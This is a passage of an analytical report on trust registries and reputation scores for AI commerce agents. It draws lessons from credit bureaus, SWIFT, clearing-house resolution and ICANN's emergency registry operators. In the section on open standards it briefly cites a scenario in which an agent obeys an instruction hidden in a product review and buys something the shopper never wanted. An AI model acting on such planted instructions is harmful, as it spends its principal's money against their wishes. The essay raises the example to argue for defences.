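The Commission also blames the crisis on heavy borrowing, weak regulation and poor risk management, and says the collapse of the housing bubble triggered it. The downgrades were a late response to real losses on mortgages, and leaving the ratings high would have misled more investors. But the rules made the downgrades more damaging by forcing many investors to respond in the same way at once.

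Agent scores do not yet have this kind of legal force, but a similar problem could arise if, for example, an insurer covered merchants only for purchases by agents that scored at least 90. If an agent scored 89, a merchant that had dealt happily with it for years would have to refuse it or sell to it without insurance.

### When a falling score causes more failures

A drop in an agent's score can also cause further drops. ERC-8004's specification lists success rates and revenue among the data that feedback can record, and both could fall if merchants started refusing an agent because its score was low.

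Suppose an agent makes the same number of purchases at each of ten merchants, and its score is the percentage of attempted purchases that succeeded in the previous week. When merchants admit the agent, 91% of its purchases succeed. The merchants' minimum scores for admission are 90, 87, 84 and so on down to 63. In week 1, a brief technical fault lowers the success rate to 89%. The agent's owner fixes the fault before week 2.

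| Week | Merchants refusing the agent | Score at the end of the week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 89 |
| 2 | 1 | 82 |
| 3 | 3 | 64 |
| 4 | 9 | 9 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 |

The agent works as well in week 5 as it did before the fault, but nobody will deal with it. Each refusal counts as a failed purchase, which lowers its score and leads to more refusals.

Whether such a loop dies out depends on how strongly each fall feeds the next. If every point lost causes a further *f* points to be lost, an initial fall of *d* points grows to

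*d* + *d* × *f* + *d* × *f*² + … = *d* / (1 − *f*), as long as *f* is less than 1.

When *f* is 0.5, an initial fall of 2 points grows to a total of 4 and then stops. When *f* is 1 or more, as in the table, the score keeps falling until every merchant has refused the agent.

Margin calls can create the same kind of loop. Some traders sell assets to pay them, which can push prices down further and lead to new calls. But the loop often stops, and members of UK clearing houses paid the higher calls of April 2025.

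A clearing member can stop the process by paying, and can then continue trading. An agent that has fallen below a threshold usually has nothing comparable to offer, though a reputation service could let its owner put down a deposit while the score recovers. Margin calls also respond to losses that have already happened, whereas the agent's later "failures" in the table happened only because merchants refused it.

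No one seems to have documented a spiral like this among real agents. A careful operator could prevent the one in the table by ignoring purchases that merchants refused. The agent's score would then return to 91 at the end of week 2, and the first merchant would readmit it. This fix would fail if all ten merchants had a threshold of 90, because they would all refuse the agent after week 1. Without new purchases, its score would stay at 89 indefinitely. Merchants could avoid this by still accepting small orders from agents just below the threshold, perhaps with the shopper's confirmation.

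An operator could also make scores change more slowly by counting a longer history, but merchants would then take longer to learn that an agent had become dangerous. Suppose thieves hijack an agent whose ratings average 95, and every victim rates it zero. Its average drops below 90 after 3 victims if it has 50 earlier ratings, but only after 56 victims if it has 1,000.

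## Capture and exclusion by whoever runs the service

An operator can also make a score wrong on purpose. It could mark down agents that compete with its own, remove agents that a government dislikes, or raise the price of a listing that merchants have come to require. In each case the service works as the people who control it intend, at its users' expense, without any malfunction or stolen key.

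### Owners, large members and governments

Capture means someone other than a trust service's intended users controls its decisions. That could be the company that owns the service, a few dominant members or a government.

A registry's operator can raise fees until leaving becomes cheaper than staying. Suppose moving to another registry would cost a merchant $8,000 once, in new software and lost sales, and the merchant plans four years ahead. The operator can then charge up to $2,000 a year more than a rival before the merchant gains by moving. Biased scores are much harder for merchants to spot than higher fees. If the operator also sold a shopping agent and took two points off rival agents' scores, an agent that deserved 91 would get 89, and every merchant that requires at least 90 would refuse it.

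A developer could test for this by enrolling two identical agents, one under the operator's own brand, if the operator allows it, and one under another name. Suppose merchants refuse 4% of requests from the operator-branded agent and 6% from the other. With 10,000 requests from each, the gap is more than six times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. With 100 requests from each, the gap is smaller than its standard error and could easily be due to chance. Only a developer large enough to send many requests could therefore detect a bias of this size.

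Dominant members can also use the rules on who may join to exclude competitors. Banks used to own both Visa and Mastercard, and each network barred its American member banks from issuing American Express or Discover cards. The US government sued in 1998. A federal court ruled against the networks in 2001, but their appeals lasted until 2004. Removing the rules took six years even though they were well known. A rule that looks like a safety measure, such as a high capital or insurance requirement, would be harder to challenge.

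Governments can order an operator to cut someone off or hand over its records, and may forbid it to tell anyone. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury began subpoenaing records from SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. The public found out from newspapers in June 2006. If merchants keep their own copies of an agent registry, its operator would have little to hand over about individual purchases. A service that issues a token at every sale, as Experian's does, could hold a record of where each shopper's agent has shopped.

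The table applies these routes to an agent trust service.

| Who captures it | Power over users | What could stay hidden | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Sets fees, scores and the order of listings | Small deductions from rivals' scores | Matched test agents, or an outside audit of the formula |
| Dominant members | Write the entry rules | The real reason for a strict rule | Minutes, voting records, and a comparison of the rule with actual losses |
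| Government | Orders removals or demands records | Orders that the operator must keep secret | Court filings, leaks, or published counts of orders |

### A check before the request arrives

theCUBE Research's *The Agent Economy Is Building Itself a Credit Bureau* states the danger most directly, concluding that whoever runs the registry "holds a switch". It bases this on Fastly's version of the Experian service, which verifies an agent's identity, authority, intent and payment credentials at the network edge. An agent that fails never reaches the shop's own software, so the shop can't review the order and choose to accept it.

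Merchants install that switch and can bypass it for an agent they know, so the operator's power depends on how many of them do. If 900 of 1,000 merchants leave the standard rule on, an agent that loses its listing loses access to 900 shops that day, and its developer then has to persuade each merchant separately to let it back in.

The article compares the registries with credit bureaus. A private company keeps a file on someone and uses a secret formula to score them on behaviour they never agreed to have observed. Their access to the economy depends on that score. According to the article, it took fifty years and several laws to restrain credit bureaus. It arguably took longer, since the company that became Equifax opened in 1899 and the US Congress didn't pass the Fair Credit Reporting Act until 1970. The Act lets people see their files and dispute mistakes, and it requires a lender that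 refuses someone because of a credit report to tell them so.

Experian is one of the three big American credit bureaus, so it already has staff and systems for handling disputes. But the Fair Credit Reporting Act protects individual consumers. A court might apply it to a score for a shopper's agent by treating the score as a report on the shopper. The Act would probably not help a company whose purchasing agent lost its standing.

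A developer can retire an agent with a bad record and enrol a new one, an option that borrowers with bad credit histories don't have. Experian's link between agent and person makes this harder, which is necessary because fraudsters would do the same thing.

theCUBE Research proposes that no organisation should both supply the evidence about an agent and give the verdict. Experian issues the token, keeps the registry and computes the score, so it would fail this test. Credit rating agencies had a related conflict before 2008, when the firms whose products they graded also paid them. The article also wants separate grades for five questions instead of one score:

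- who is acting
- on whose authority
- how the agent has behaved
- who controls the systems it runs on
- who answers when something goes wrong

An owner with a complaint would need someone to keep the record, someone neutral to judge the case and someone with money to pay. According to the paper, nobody has set up the last two.

Splitting up the work can also make it unclear who is responsible. Hong Kong's futures market divided its functions among three companies, and in 1987 it was unclear which of them should have acted. The article is also partly promotional, since it ends by offering the services of Agentcy Labs, which wants to certify who controls an agent's systems and keep the log of trust decisions. Its observation about the network edge still holds, because it follows from the published designs.

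### Banks and a prosecutor

SWIFT shows how control of a shared service can be used to exclude users. More than 11,000 institutions use it to send each other payment instructions, though it moves no money itself. In March 2012 the European Union ordered it to stop serving sanctioned Iranian banks, and it disconnected around 30. In 2022 the EU had it cut off seven Russian banks in March and three more in June. Gazprombank stayed connected because European countries were still paying it for gas. A bank without SWIFT can still send instructions by other routes, but they are slower and fewer banks accept them.

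The November 2018 episode is more troubling for anyone designing a registry. The United States had left the nuclear agreement with Iran and restored its sanctions. The EU had done neither, and it had just updated a law that forbade European companies to comply with the American sanctions. SWIFT suspended some Iranian banks anyway, saying it was protecting the stability of the global financial system. SWIFT is a European company owned by its users and overseen by central banks, but American pressure still seems to have decided the matter.

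Sanctioned banks could appeal to the EU courts. In January 2013, the EU's General Court annulled the sanctions listing of Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, but the measures stayed in force while EU governments appealed. The governments lost in 2016, when the bank had been off SWIFT for almost four years, longer than a small software company would last without customers.

The United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), in February 2025. That May, the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled his email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the ICC. It said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection of its sanctioned official".

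In both versions, Khan lost access to Microsoft's services, but neither establishes who disabled his account. Microsoft's wording fits either the company doing it or the court's own administrators doing it to protect everyone else's accounts. Either could disable an account on a hosted service, and an outsider would see the same result. Reports in October 2025 said the ICC would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package.

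In these cases, governments acted openly, under published sanctions, against targets they could name. Many people will think some of the exclusions were right. The cases show that operators of shared infrastructure comply when a powerful state insists, and perhaps even before it makes a formal demand. They don't show that card networks or Experian have excluded an honest agent for bad reasons, and there seems to be no recorded case of that so far.

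### Whether an open standard removes the gatekeeper

Payment firms and standards bodies reply that nobody needs to own this layer. Mehta argues this on behalf of Worldpay, a payment company now part of Global Payments, in *Agentic commerce needs a trust layer no one owns*. Mehta imagines an agent that has placed legitimate orders with 500 merchants. At the 501st, it follows an instruction hidden in a product review to buy something the shopper never wanted. The signature and payment token are both valid. The only clue is that the order doesn't fit the agent's past behavior, which no single merchant can see.

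Mehta argues that private trust schemes don't help much because an agent that has proved itself under one network's scheme has to start again at a merchant that uses another. The solution should resemble HTTPS, the standard behind the padlock in a browser, which works the same way for a global bank and a corner shop and which anyone can implement or inspect. A large company could build a closed alternative and lead for a while, but its credentials would lose value as soon as agents shopped elsewhere.

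Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance, takes a similar view in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026). Shikiar writes that no one company can vouch for every agent, and that none should try. Shikiar cites the passkey as a precedent, a replacement for passwords that works across billions of accounts and belongs to no single vendor.

The comparison with HTTPS is a good one, but it does not support Mehta's conclusion. Nobody owns HTTPS, yet a few browser makers decide which certificate authorities to trust, and they ended DigiNotar's business within weeks. Website owners are protected because dozens of authorities sell certificates that browsers treat alike, so an owner refused by one can usually buy from another.

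Agent services do not have that arrangement yet. Their technical formats are largely open, and most of the decisions are not.

| Part of the system | Who can use or change it | Who decides about a particular agent |
|---|---|---|
| Format for signing requests | Anyone can implement Web Bot Auth, which an internet standards group is developing | Nobody |
| Entry to a card network's directory | Visa or Mastercard | The same network |
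| Score for conduct | Experian, Worldpay or another scorer, each with a private formula | The scorer |
| Treatment at the network edge | The content delivery network writes the ready-made rule | The merchant, if it changes the rule |

Mehta accepts part of this. Worldpay scores agents across the merchants it serves, and Mehta says that scores, thresholds and models should stay private even if the methods for identifying agents, recording shoppers' wishes and revoking hijacked agents are shared. Secrecy makes it harder for fraudsters to study the thresholds, but it also prevents an agent's owner from challenging them. An open signature format does little for an agent that every major scorer has given a low score.

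theCUBE Research gives Web Bot Auth credit for restraint here. The standard verifies who sent a request and deliberately leaves reputation out. Amazon's web firewall, Akamai and Vercel already use it to filter agents, so a standard can spread without making judgements about anyone.

Worldpay contributes to the Agentic AI Foundation, one of the bodies that write these standards. The foundation's Platinum members are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. These members compete with each other, which makes it difficult for any one of them to capture the foundation. They might still agree on rules that suit large suppliers, such as requiring an expensive audit for every new agent.

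### Who controls Agent Name Service

Agent Name Service (ANS), which ties an agent to an internet domain name, is the best test of the claim that nobody is in charge, because its rules are public. When the Linux Foundation (2026) announced its plans for the project in June, it promised a system free of proprietary registries and centralized control. An executive of the network company Infoblox went further, saying there would be "no gatekeeper".

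Control over the Agent Name Service's text is fairly well spread. According to the project's site, a technical steering committee guides its direction and settles decisions escalated to it, while separate teams review changes to each set of documents or code and are responsible for releases. The site has a page on the committee's members, so outsiders can check who employs them. By comparison, Agent Community, which promotes a rival .agent domain, opens its governance discussions only on request and keeps no public archive of them.

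Four people from Cisco, a small consultancy and OWASP, a software security non-profit, wrote the original ANS paper. GoDaddy now has a large part in the project. It pledged an implementation, according to *GoDaddy Pledges to Submit ANS Service to Linux Foundation*, and one of its employees is the lead author of the April 2026 draft, with the same four people as co-authors. A GoDaddy employee proposed on November 16 to change the specification's status to "Active", according to Le Fil IA's *Le standard ANS fait du nom de domaine l'identité des agents IA* (2026), an article that AI agents wrote and no human checked before publication. Three days later the project had not accepted the change. If that is right, GoDaddy's staff need other people's agreement, though three days is a short time for a committee to decide.

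Cloudflare, GoDaddy and Infoblox support ANS and are also initial members of DNS-AID, a companion project for finding agents, which the Linux Foundation (2026) launched in May. Cloudflare also checks agents' signatures for merchants. None of this is improper, and a standard without such companies would probably not be widely adopted. But a rule that suited all three companies would face few well-funded opponents.

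If the committee went wrong, other developers could copy the openly licensed code and continue without the committee. That protects the specification much better than it protects an agent that wants to register.

Several parties can block an agent's registration under the design by Courtney and colleagues. A domain company can suspend the agent's name, and the registration authority can reject the application. The agent also needs an identity certificate from a private certificate authority, because industry rules forbid public authorities from issuing certificates that contain ANS names. An applicant rejected by the private authority therefore cannot get the certificate from one of the web's dozens of competing public authorities.

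The public log would not show a refused application. It records an agent's registration once the registration is active, and later its renewal, expiry or revocation. Everything before activation stays in the registration authority's own database. An authority could reject every application from one country or one competitor, and someone reading the log would see only that no such agents had registered. Recording refusals with the reason, perhaps without the applicant's name, would fix this with little effort.

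Agents already on the list have more protection. Independent monitors can report that an agent no longer matches its registration, but the authority must not act on a single monitor's report and must verify the evidence itself. It then suppresses the agent, which removes it from search results and can be undone. Revocation is permanent. The authority must revoke when control of the domain passes to someone else, and it also revokes when domain checks keep failing. A search service can also leave an agent out of its results without telling anyone.

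The draft relies on competition to guard against a bad authority. Any organisation may run an authority, and an agent could register with one company and have another keep the log. At first, however, only one authority exists, and the project's software configures users' systems to trust it. Later, the software would download a list of all "compliant" authorities from a federation registry. Whoever keeps that list would have much the same power as the browser makers. The draft leaves fees, dispute resolution and stewardship of the root certificate to a future paper.

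### When users own the service

One remedy is to let the users own the operator. Members long owned most clearing houses, but the Chicago Mercantile Exchange became a shareholder company in 2000, and the London Stock Exchange's parent took control of LCH in 2013. DTCC, which clears most American share trading, still belongs to its users.

Whether a service's owners gain from admitting a new member depends partly on whether they compete with it. Suppose ten dealers own a clearing house and together earn $100 million a year from their customers, or $10 million each. If an eleventh joins and competition cuts the total to $88 million, each dealer earns $8 million, so the original ten each lose $2 million a year by admitting the newcomer. If outside investors owned the clearing house instead and collected a fee on each trade, they would welcome the new member.

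Clearing houses with different kinds of owners have set capital requirements that kept smaller firms out. Around 2010, LCH's service for interest rate swaps and the Intercontinental Exchange's clearing house for credit default swaps both required members to have $5 billion of capital. Banks owned most of LCH, while the Intercontinental Exchange was a listed company. But the Intercontinental Exchange needed the big dealers' trades, shared profits with them and gave them seats on its risk committee. The New York Times reported that three clearing houses had told Bank of New York Mellon that its derivatives business had too little capital to join. In 2011 the American regulator barred clearing houses from requiring more than $50 million, which made it easier for smaller firms to join under both kinds of ownership.

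The effect of ownership on fees is hard to measure. A clearing house owned by its members can return any surplus through lower charges, and DTCC has traditionally run close to cost, while outside investors expect a profit. But the founding banks of LCH's swaps service kept a share of its surplus after the sale, and trading volumes, technology and regulation were changing at the same time. Comparing fees before and after the sale would therefore show very little about the effect of ownership.

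Ownership should matter most for risk-taking. Nasdaq Clearing belongs to a listed group, which set the margins but bore only 6% of the loss beyond Einar Aas's collateral in 2018. If the members had owned the company, the people choosing the margins would have borne all of that loss. But shareholders can also favor caution. The Paris clearing house had no members' fund to absorb losses, and its share price tended to rise when it demanded more margin. Members can also be imprudent, as the conflicted directors in Kuala Lumpur showed.

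An agent registry owned jointly by merchants and developers would have less reason to overcharge them. It could still shut out newcomers, particularly if votes depended on the number of purchases and three large members made more than half of all purchases. It would also be no better able to resist a government. SWIFT is owned by its members and has still had to comply with government demands.

### A registry under public law

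*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a public or commercially independent registry for AI agents, modelled on company and land registers. Statutes largely set the rules of those registers, so an operator can't rewrite them when its business changes. Entries also have legal force. In the Torrens system of land registration, for example, registration itself confers title, and third parties can rely on the register.

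Each agent would have an entry linked to an identified person or company responsible for it. The registrar would hold that identity, and the public could search for the agent but not for the name behind it. The public entry would cover only registration and changes of ownership or legal status, and any alteration would leave a trace. Details of what the agent does would stay in a private system called a control plane, which would also send out the agent's rules and any notice that its authority has been withdrawn.

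A public registrar would deal with two of the routes to capture quite well, because it would have no shopping agent to favour and no dominant members to please. An applicant it rejected could normally ask a court to review the decision. Neither Experian nor a card network has promised as much. The statute that created the registrar would determine how much it had to explain, and to which court or regulator.

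A public registrar would do much less to prevent capture and exclusion by governments, and might make them worse, because it would hold the identity behind every registered agent. Blycha and colleagues argue that organisations should admit only registered agents, since a counterparty cannot verify an unregistered agent's authority. The more businesses follow that advice, the closer a refused registration comes to a ban on doing business through agents. They cite a November 2026 Straits Times report that Singapore is already considering whether it needs a national registry.

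*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes companies that humans own and AIs run. The law would recognise a company's act only if it carried the company's digital certificate. This would make the responsible owner much easier to find, but anyone who could withhold or cancel the certificate could stop the company from making any contract.

Making the registry public also doesn't change who runs the control plane. In Blycha and colleagues' design, only the control plane that holds an agent's records can send new entries to the registry, and withdrawals of authority also go out through that control plane. If a few commercial firms ran most of the control planes, they would have much of the power that a public registry was supposed to take away from companies. The paper's open questions include how to govern the registry and the control planes, what legislation they would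 need, and how to test whether the scheme works.

Court supervision would also have to be fast to be useful. Suppose an owner has enough savings to last 60 days without an agent's income, and an appeal takes six months. The owner would go out of business before winning. A statute could let an agent keep trading up to a small limit during the appeal, unless the registrar showed a court evidence of fraud. Dishonest owners would appeal too, so the limit would have to be low enough to keep any theft small.

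## Recovery and resolution of a failed trust service

Public registries can fail, like commercial ones. When one does, someone has to decide whether to close it or keep it running, and who pays. Financial authorities have planned for these decisions at clearing houses for more than a decade. ICANN, which coordinates internet names, has taken over several failed registries, all of them tiny.

### How an authority takes over a clearing house

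When a central counterparty (CCP) exhausts its default waterfall, it first tries recovery, which means saving itself under its own rules, for instance by asking members for more money. Resolution begins when a public authority steps into the CCP's place, according to the definition the Chicago Fed used for a conference on the subject. The authority may be a central bank, a court or an agency such as the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which also deals with failed banks. It tries to keep clearing going and the financial system stable without exposing taxpayers to losses.

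Duffie (2015), in *Resolution of Failing Central Counterparties*, sets out how a takeover could run:

1. The authority confirms that the legal conditions for a takeover hold, and consults foreign authorities.
2. It suspends members' right to terminate their contracts with the CCP.
3. It replaces senior managers if necessary, but tries to keep key staff.
4. It works out how much cash the CCP needs immediately and where to get it. If there isn't enough, it holds back payments to members.
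5. It refills the default fund and rebalances the CCP's positions, or moves the contracts to a successor, which may be a temporary "bridge" CCP.
6. It gives the renewed CCP new owners, resumes clearing and lets members resign after a cooling-off period.

If nobody can save the CCP, the authority cancels its contracts or moves them elsewhere, and divides what is left among those it owes.

The hardest decision for an authority is when to step in. If it waits until recovery has failed, it takes over a CCP with almost no money, but if it acts early, it may override a rescue that would have worked. When Duffie was writing, large users of clearing houses disagreed about what should happen to a failing CCP. The asset manager BlackRock said that once a default fund was empty, investors would rather have their money back than keep their positions, while JPMorgan wanted authorities to recapitalise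 a failed CCP so that it could continue.

Creditors' main protection is the rule that resolution must leave no creditor worse off than liquidation would have. If liquidating a CCP would return $60 of every $100 it owed a member, and the authority's plan returns only $50, the member can claim the other $10. Duffie calls the rule's application to CCPs "murky". It is hard to establish what the member would otherwise have received, because the authority chooses when to interrupt the CCP's own procedures, and those procedures could have divided the losses in several ways.

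### Seven ways to pay

In April 2024, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) set a global standard for funding the resolution of central counterparties. Its *Financial Resources and Tools for Central Counterparty Resolution* (2024) analyses seven resources and tools, and the FSB expects authorities to have a combination of them available.

| Resource or tool | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
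| Bail-in bonds | Investors lend money in normal times, and in resolution the authority cancels the debt or turns it into shares | A CCP may not be able to afford enough of them |
| Resolution fund | CCPs, their members or both pay into a pool in advance | It is legally complex and takes time to fill |
| Insurance | An insurer covers specified losses in return for a premium | The money may arrive too late |
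| Third-party support | A bank, insurer or parent company promises money | Conditions in the contract may delay or prevent payment |
| Cash calls | Members must pay more when the authority asks, up to a cap | Members may already be short of money |
| Haircuts on variation margin gains | The CCP pays members only part of what they have gained on their positions | Nobody can know in advance how much this will raise |
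| Equity write-down | The CCP's owners lose their investment first | Most CCPs have little equity |

A haircut works because the daily gains and losses of a CCP's members normally cancel out. Suppose prices move so that some members owe $100 million and others are due $100 million. If a failed member was supposed to pay $30 million of that, the CCP collects only $70 million. It then pays each member with a gain 70 cents on the dollar, which leaves no shortfall for that day.

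The haircut can hurt firms that took no risk. A pension fund might gain $10 million on a cleared swap and lose $10 million on futures it held elsewhere to hedge the swap. With a 30% haircut on its gain, it receives $7 million but still pays $10 million. Duffie would prefer to spread losses across all members in proportion to the risk they bring, because a moderate loss for everyone does less damage than a large loss for the firms whose positions gained.

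Cash calls are more predictable, but members don't always pay on time. After a Korean broker defaulted in December 2013, other members of its clearing house had about a month to refill the guarantee fund. Some missed the deadline, and the clearing house postponed the payments until the end of March. This happened even in calm markets, which suggests more caution than the FSB's view that the risk of non-payment is low.

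Much of the argument over the seven tools is about who should pay. According to the FSB's summary of responses to its consultation, most CCPs wanted to drop bail-in bonds, resolution funds or both, tools that would have raised their costs. Most respondents representing clearing members wanted to keep them. ISDA, a derivatives trade association, warned in its *Response to FSB on CCP Resolution Resources* (2023) that relying too much on cash calls and haircuts could severely damage confidence in the market. Its members include the banks that would have to pay. Several CCPs also objected that the FSB had offered no figures to show a need for the extra resources.

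### How ready the authorities are

The FSB's *2025 Resolution Report* (2026) states that all 14 CCPs that are systemically important in more than one country now have a resolution regime and a crisis management group, which brings together authorities from the countries concerned. Ten of the groups reported access to tools reserved for resolution, and nearly half had rehearsed sharing information and coordinating. The authorities still saw problems with moving all of a CCP's members to another CCP during a six-month wind-down, and with refilling an exhausted default fund.

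The drill that 38 CCPs held in November 2025 was narrower because it simulated the failure of a shared member, not of a CCP. The Bank of England reports that some members gave up on optional auctions and on taking over the failed firm's clients when these clashed with compulsory tasks. Participants asked the CCPs to agree on file formats and on when a position should carry a plus or minus sign. The simulated firm was supposed to be among the five largest members at each CCP, but some CCPs gave it an unrealistically narrow range of products, and some assumed that only a few of its clients would want to move.

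These are useful things to discover in a drill, and most are easy to fix. But a real resolution would probably be much harder. Duffie points out that the better protected a CCP is, the more likely it is that only the collapse of several very large members could bring it down. Those firms would be defaulting on many other obligations at the same time.

Singh and Turing (2018), in *Central Counterparties Resolution*, doubt that plans for resolving a failed central counterparty (CCP) amount to resolution. When a bank fails, an authority can separate the good loans and deposits from the bad loans. A CCP has only one business. If losses have exhausted its margin and default fund, its method of estimating risk was wrong, and a bridge CCP would inherit the same method. Most of the other tools involve asking surviving members for more money, as already happened during recovery. If members could not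 or would not pay, taxpayers would have to.

Singh and Turing put the long-term debt of the London Stock Exchange's parent company at about $1.3 billion, against $7.5 billion in the default funds of its clearing house, LCH. Converting all that debt into shares would have covered only a fraction of a loss large enough to empty the funds. They want members to have a real option to liquidate a failed clearing house, and governments to suspend compulsory clearing for the products that caused the failure.

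Authorities have made progress since Duffie (2014) argued in *Financial Market Infrastructure* that they could not yet safely resolve key clearing firms. The 2024 standard includes outside money, such as bonds and insurance, but the tools most often available to the 14 groups are cash calls, haircuts and equity write-downs. All three take money from a CCP's members or owners, so the critics' main objection still has force.

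### Losses that do not start with a default

A CCP can also lose money when all its members are paying on time, for example through fraud, a cyberattack or the failure of a supplier. Regulators call these non-default losses. Planning for them is less advanced, and a few authorities in the FSB's January report identified possible gaps in their resources. A trust service guarantees nobody's debts, so nearly all its serious failures would be of this kind.

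The case for making members pay is weaker when a loss doesn't come from a default. Members join a CCP to share the risk of default, but they have little influence over its computer security, and the FSB notes that making them pay for a security failure might discourage them from clearing. Many CCPs leave non-default losses to their owners, though some pass losses on investments and safekeeping to members. By the same reasoning, the operator of a registry should pay first if someone steals its signing key.

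Non-default losses can also be easier to separate from the rest of the business. Singh and Turing accept that an authority might be able to move a hacked CCP's whole clearing operation into a clean company, because the hack is not evidence of how well or badly the CCP estimates risk.

Whether this would work for a registry depends on what went wrong. If thieves stole the signing key but the vetting was sound, a successor could take over the list of agents and sign with a new key. If the registry had been admitting impostors for months, the successor would inherit a bad list, just as a bridge CCP would inherit bad margins. The successor would have to vet the agents again.

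### What a registry would need

No agent registry appears to have published a resolution plan, so the following comparison is inferred from the plans for CCPs.

| A failed CCP needs | A failed registry needs | Can money supply it during the crisis? |
|---|---|---|
| Uninterrupted clearing | Key lookups, revocations and renewals | Partly, by paying for staff and servers |
| A new default fund | A clean signing key that merchants already recognise | No |
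| Reliable records of positions | A copy of the enrolment records from before the intrusion | No |
| A bridge or successor CCP | A named successor with tested software | Rarely at short notice |
| An authority with legal powers | Someone whose decision binds the operator and reaches merchants abroad | No |
| A way to share losses | Compensation for people who trusted false credentials | Yes |

Recovery planning for a registry should start with renewing credentials and publishing revocations. Credentials that last only a day would all expire during a week without renewals, and no pause in revocations would be safe. Enrollment of new agents could stop for a week without much harm. A reputation service would be harder to hand over than a registry, because its successor would need the scoring formula as well as the records.

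The successor should have its own signing key, not a spare copy of the registry's. Merchants' software would already hold the matching public key but would not accept it until the switch to the successor. An independent company should keep copies of the enrolment records, an arrangement known as escrow. Some copies should be several weeks old, because an intruder may have altered the newest ones.

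Settling who has authority across borders is probably the hardest part. Duffie cites a financial industry group that wanted every country to respect the decisions of a failed institution's home authority, because courts in two countries had claimed jurisdiction over the same dispute during the 2008 crisis. A registry might have its headquarters in one country, its servers in another and merchants in fifty. Contracts could partly solve this. If merchants, operators and successors all agreed in advance who could order a switch, the order would not have to wait for fifty governments to approve it.

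If an authority spends a failed registry's money on keeping it running, the no-worse-off rule requires that claimants still receive at least what liquidation would have paid them. Suppose the registry has $10 million, and merchants have valid claims of $20 million for fraud committed with forged credentials. Liquidation would pay the merchants 50 cents on the dollar. If the authority first spent $4 million on keeping the registry running, they would receive only 30 cents. Making up the difference would cost another $4 million.

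The people who still use a registry should therefore pay to keep it running, not those it has already harmed. A fee of one cent on each of 400 million annual purchases would raise $4 million a year. The operator should still lose its own money before the fund pays out. Even a generous fund could only cover financial losses, such as a shop's stolen headset, and could not make a patient's leaked records private again.

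### Standby operators for internet names

A scheme much like this already exists for internet names. Every generic domain ending, such as .shop, has a registry operator that keeps the master list of names under it. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a Californian non-profit, coordinates the system through contracts with these operators. *Emergency Back-end Registry Operator* describes how ICANN can temporarily replace an operator that fails.

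Three organisations are on standby: Nominet, which runs the .uk ending, and its Canadian and Chinese counterparts. They keep only five functions going:

- directing visitors to the right addresses
- the system through which sellers register names
- the public lookup service, long known as Whois, which gives details of registrations
- deposits of the registry's data in escrow
- the digital signatures that let a visitor's computer detect forged addresses, a system called DNSSEC

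Nominet's *Emergency Rescue* puts the trigger at four hours of total downtime in a week for addresses or signatures. For Whois, the trigger is 24 hours, according to the trade news site Domain Incite. Each registry operator must also provide a financial bond, which pays for the standby operator if the registry goes out of business.

Under ICANN's *Emergency Back-End Registry Operator Agreement* (2019), a single event director takes charge once ICANN declares an emergency. The director arranges the release of the escrowed data and coordinates changes to the root zone, the internet's top-level list of where to find each domain ending. A standby operator must pass an inspection before it can take over a failed registry, and the contract provides for yearly exercises after that. The operator does not have to answer the public's questions, and it must destroy the personal data within 90 days of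 the emergency's end.

ICANN has used the scheme for seven endings.

| Ending | Takeover | Names registered | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| .wed | December 2017 | 39 | The owner's business failed, and it switched off Whois for a week |
| .desi | October 2023 | 1,743 | The owner gave up after selling few names |
| .nowruz | July 2024 | About a dozen | A supplier turned off services after its contract with the owner ended |
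| .pars, .shia, .tci and a Persian-script ending | About a week after .nowruz | None | The same owner and supplier as .nowruz |

Nominet took over all seven registries. These cases show that a prepared successor can take over a registry through contracts alone, without a new law or a government rescue. But the seven held only about 1,800 domain names in total, so nobody knows how well the scheme would work for millions. It also does not cover some of the older top-level domains.

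A clear trigger can also be misused. Domain Incite reports that when the owner of .wed was about to lose its contract with its technical supplier, it turned off Whois, hoping to keep its customers' names working. An operator that wants to abandon an agent registry might also find a deliberate failure cheaper than an orderly closure, unless its bond covers the full cost of the handover.

ICANN does not rescue every registry that passes a limit. The .gdn domain ending exceeded the limit on Whois downtime in 2021, reportedly for the third time, and ICANN sent a warning and let the owner fix the problem. The ending had another long outage in 2022. It had about 11,000 names, several times as many as all seven rescued endings together. Giving the owner time was reasonable for a lookup service, but doing the same after a key is stolen would give the thief more time to use it.

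The takeovers are also not always brief. ICANN's *FAQ About Emergency Back-end Registry Operators (EBERO)* gives 12 months as the preferred maximum. The owner of the .wed top-level domain fought the end of its contract for almost three years. ICANN then planned to auction the domain, but had still not done so in July 2024.

The .desi case is the most useful one for agent registries. Before the handover, ICANN removed the records that let computers check .desi's signatures, according to a message on ICANN's gtld-tech mailing list (2023). Visitors could still reach .desi sites, but without that protection against forged addresses. Nominet later moved .nowruz with its signatures intact. An agent registry could not use the .desi method even for a day, because an agent's credential is worthless if nobody can check its signature.

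Agent registries also have no equivalent of the DNS root zone, where ICANN can change an entry and computers everywhere start using the new operator without their owners doing anything. Merchants get agents' keys from separate directories, such as Visa's and Mastercard's, and there is no shared list above those directories that could redirect all merchants to a successor. Content delivery networks could partly fill this role, because one company can update the checks for thousands of merchants at once. That would speed up recovery but also give those companies even more control over which registries merchants trust.

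### Supervisors of technology suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, takes another approach to technology companies that many banks depend on. It lets European supervisors designate critical suppliers, inspect them and recommend changes. They designated the first 19 in November 2025, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. They can fine a supplier that obstructs an inspection up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover per day, for up to six months. As a last resort, national authorities can order banks to suspend or end their use of a supplier.

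In the UK, the Treasury decides which suppliers are critical. The Bank of England and the financial regulators can then require them to test their defences, report incidents and rehearse their response with the firms that rely on them. The rules apply only to services that suppliers sell to the financial sector.

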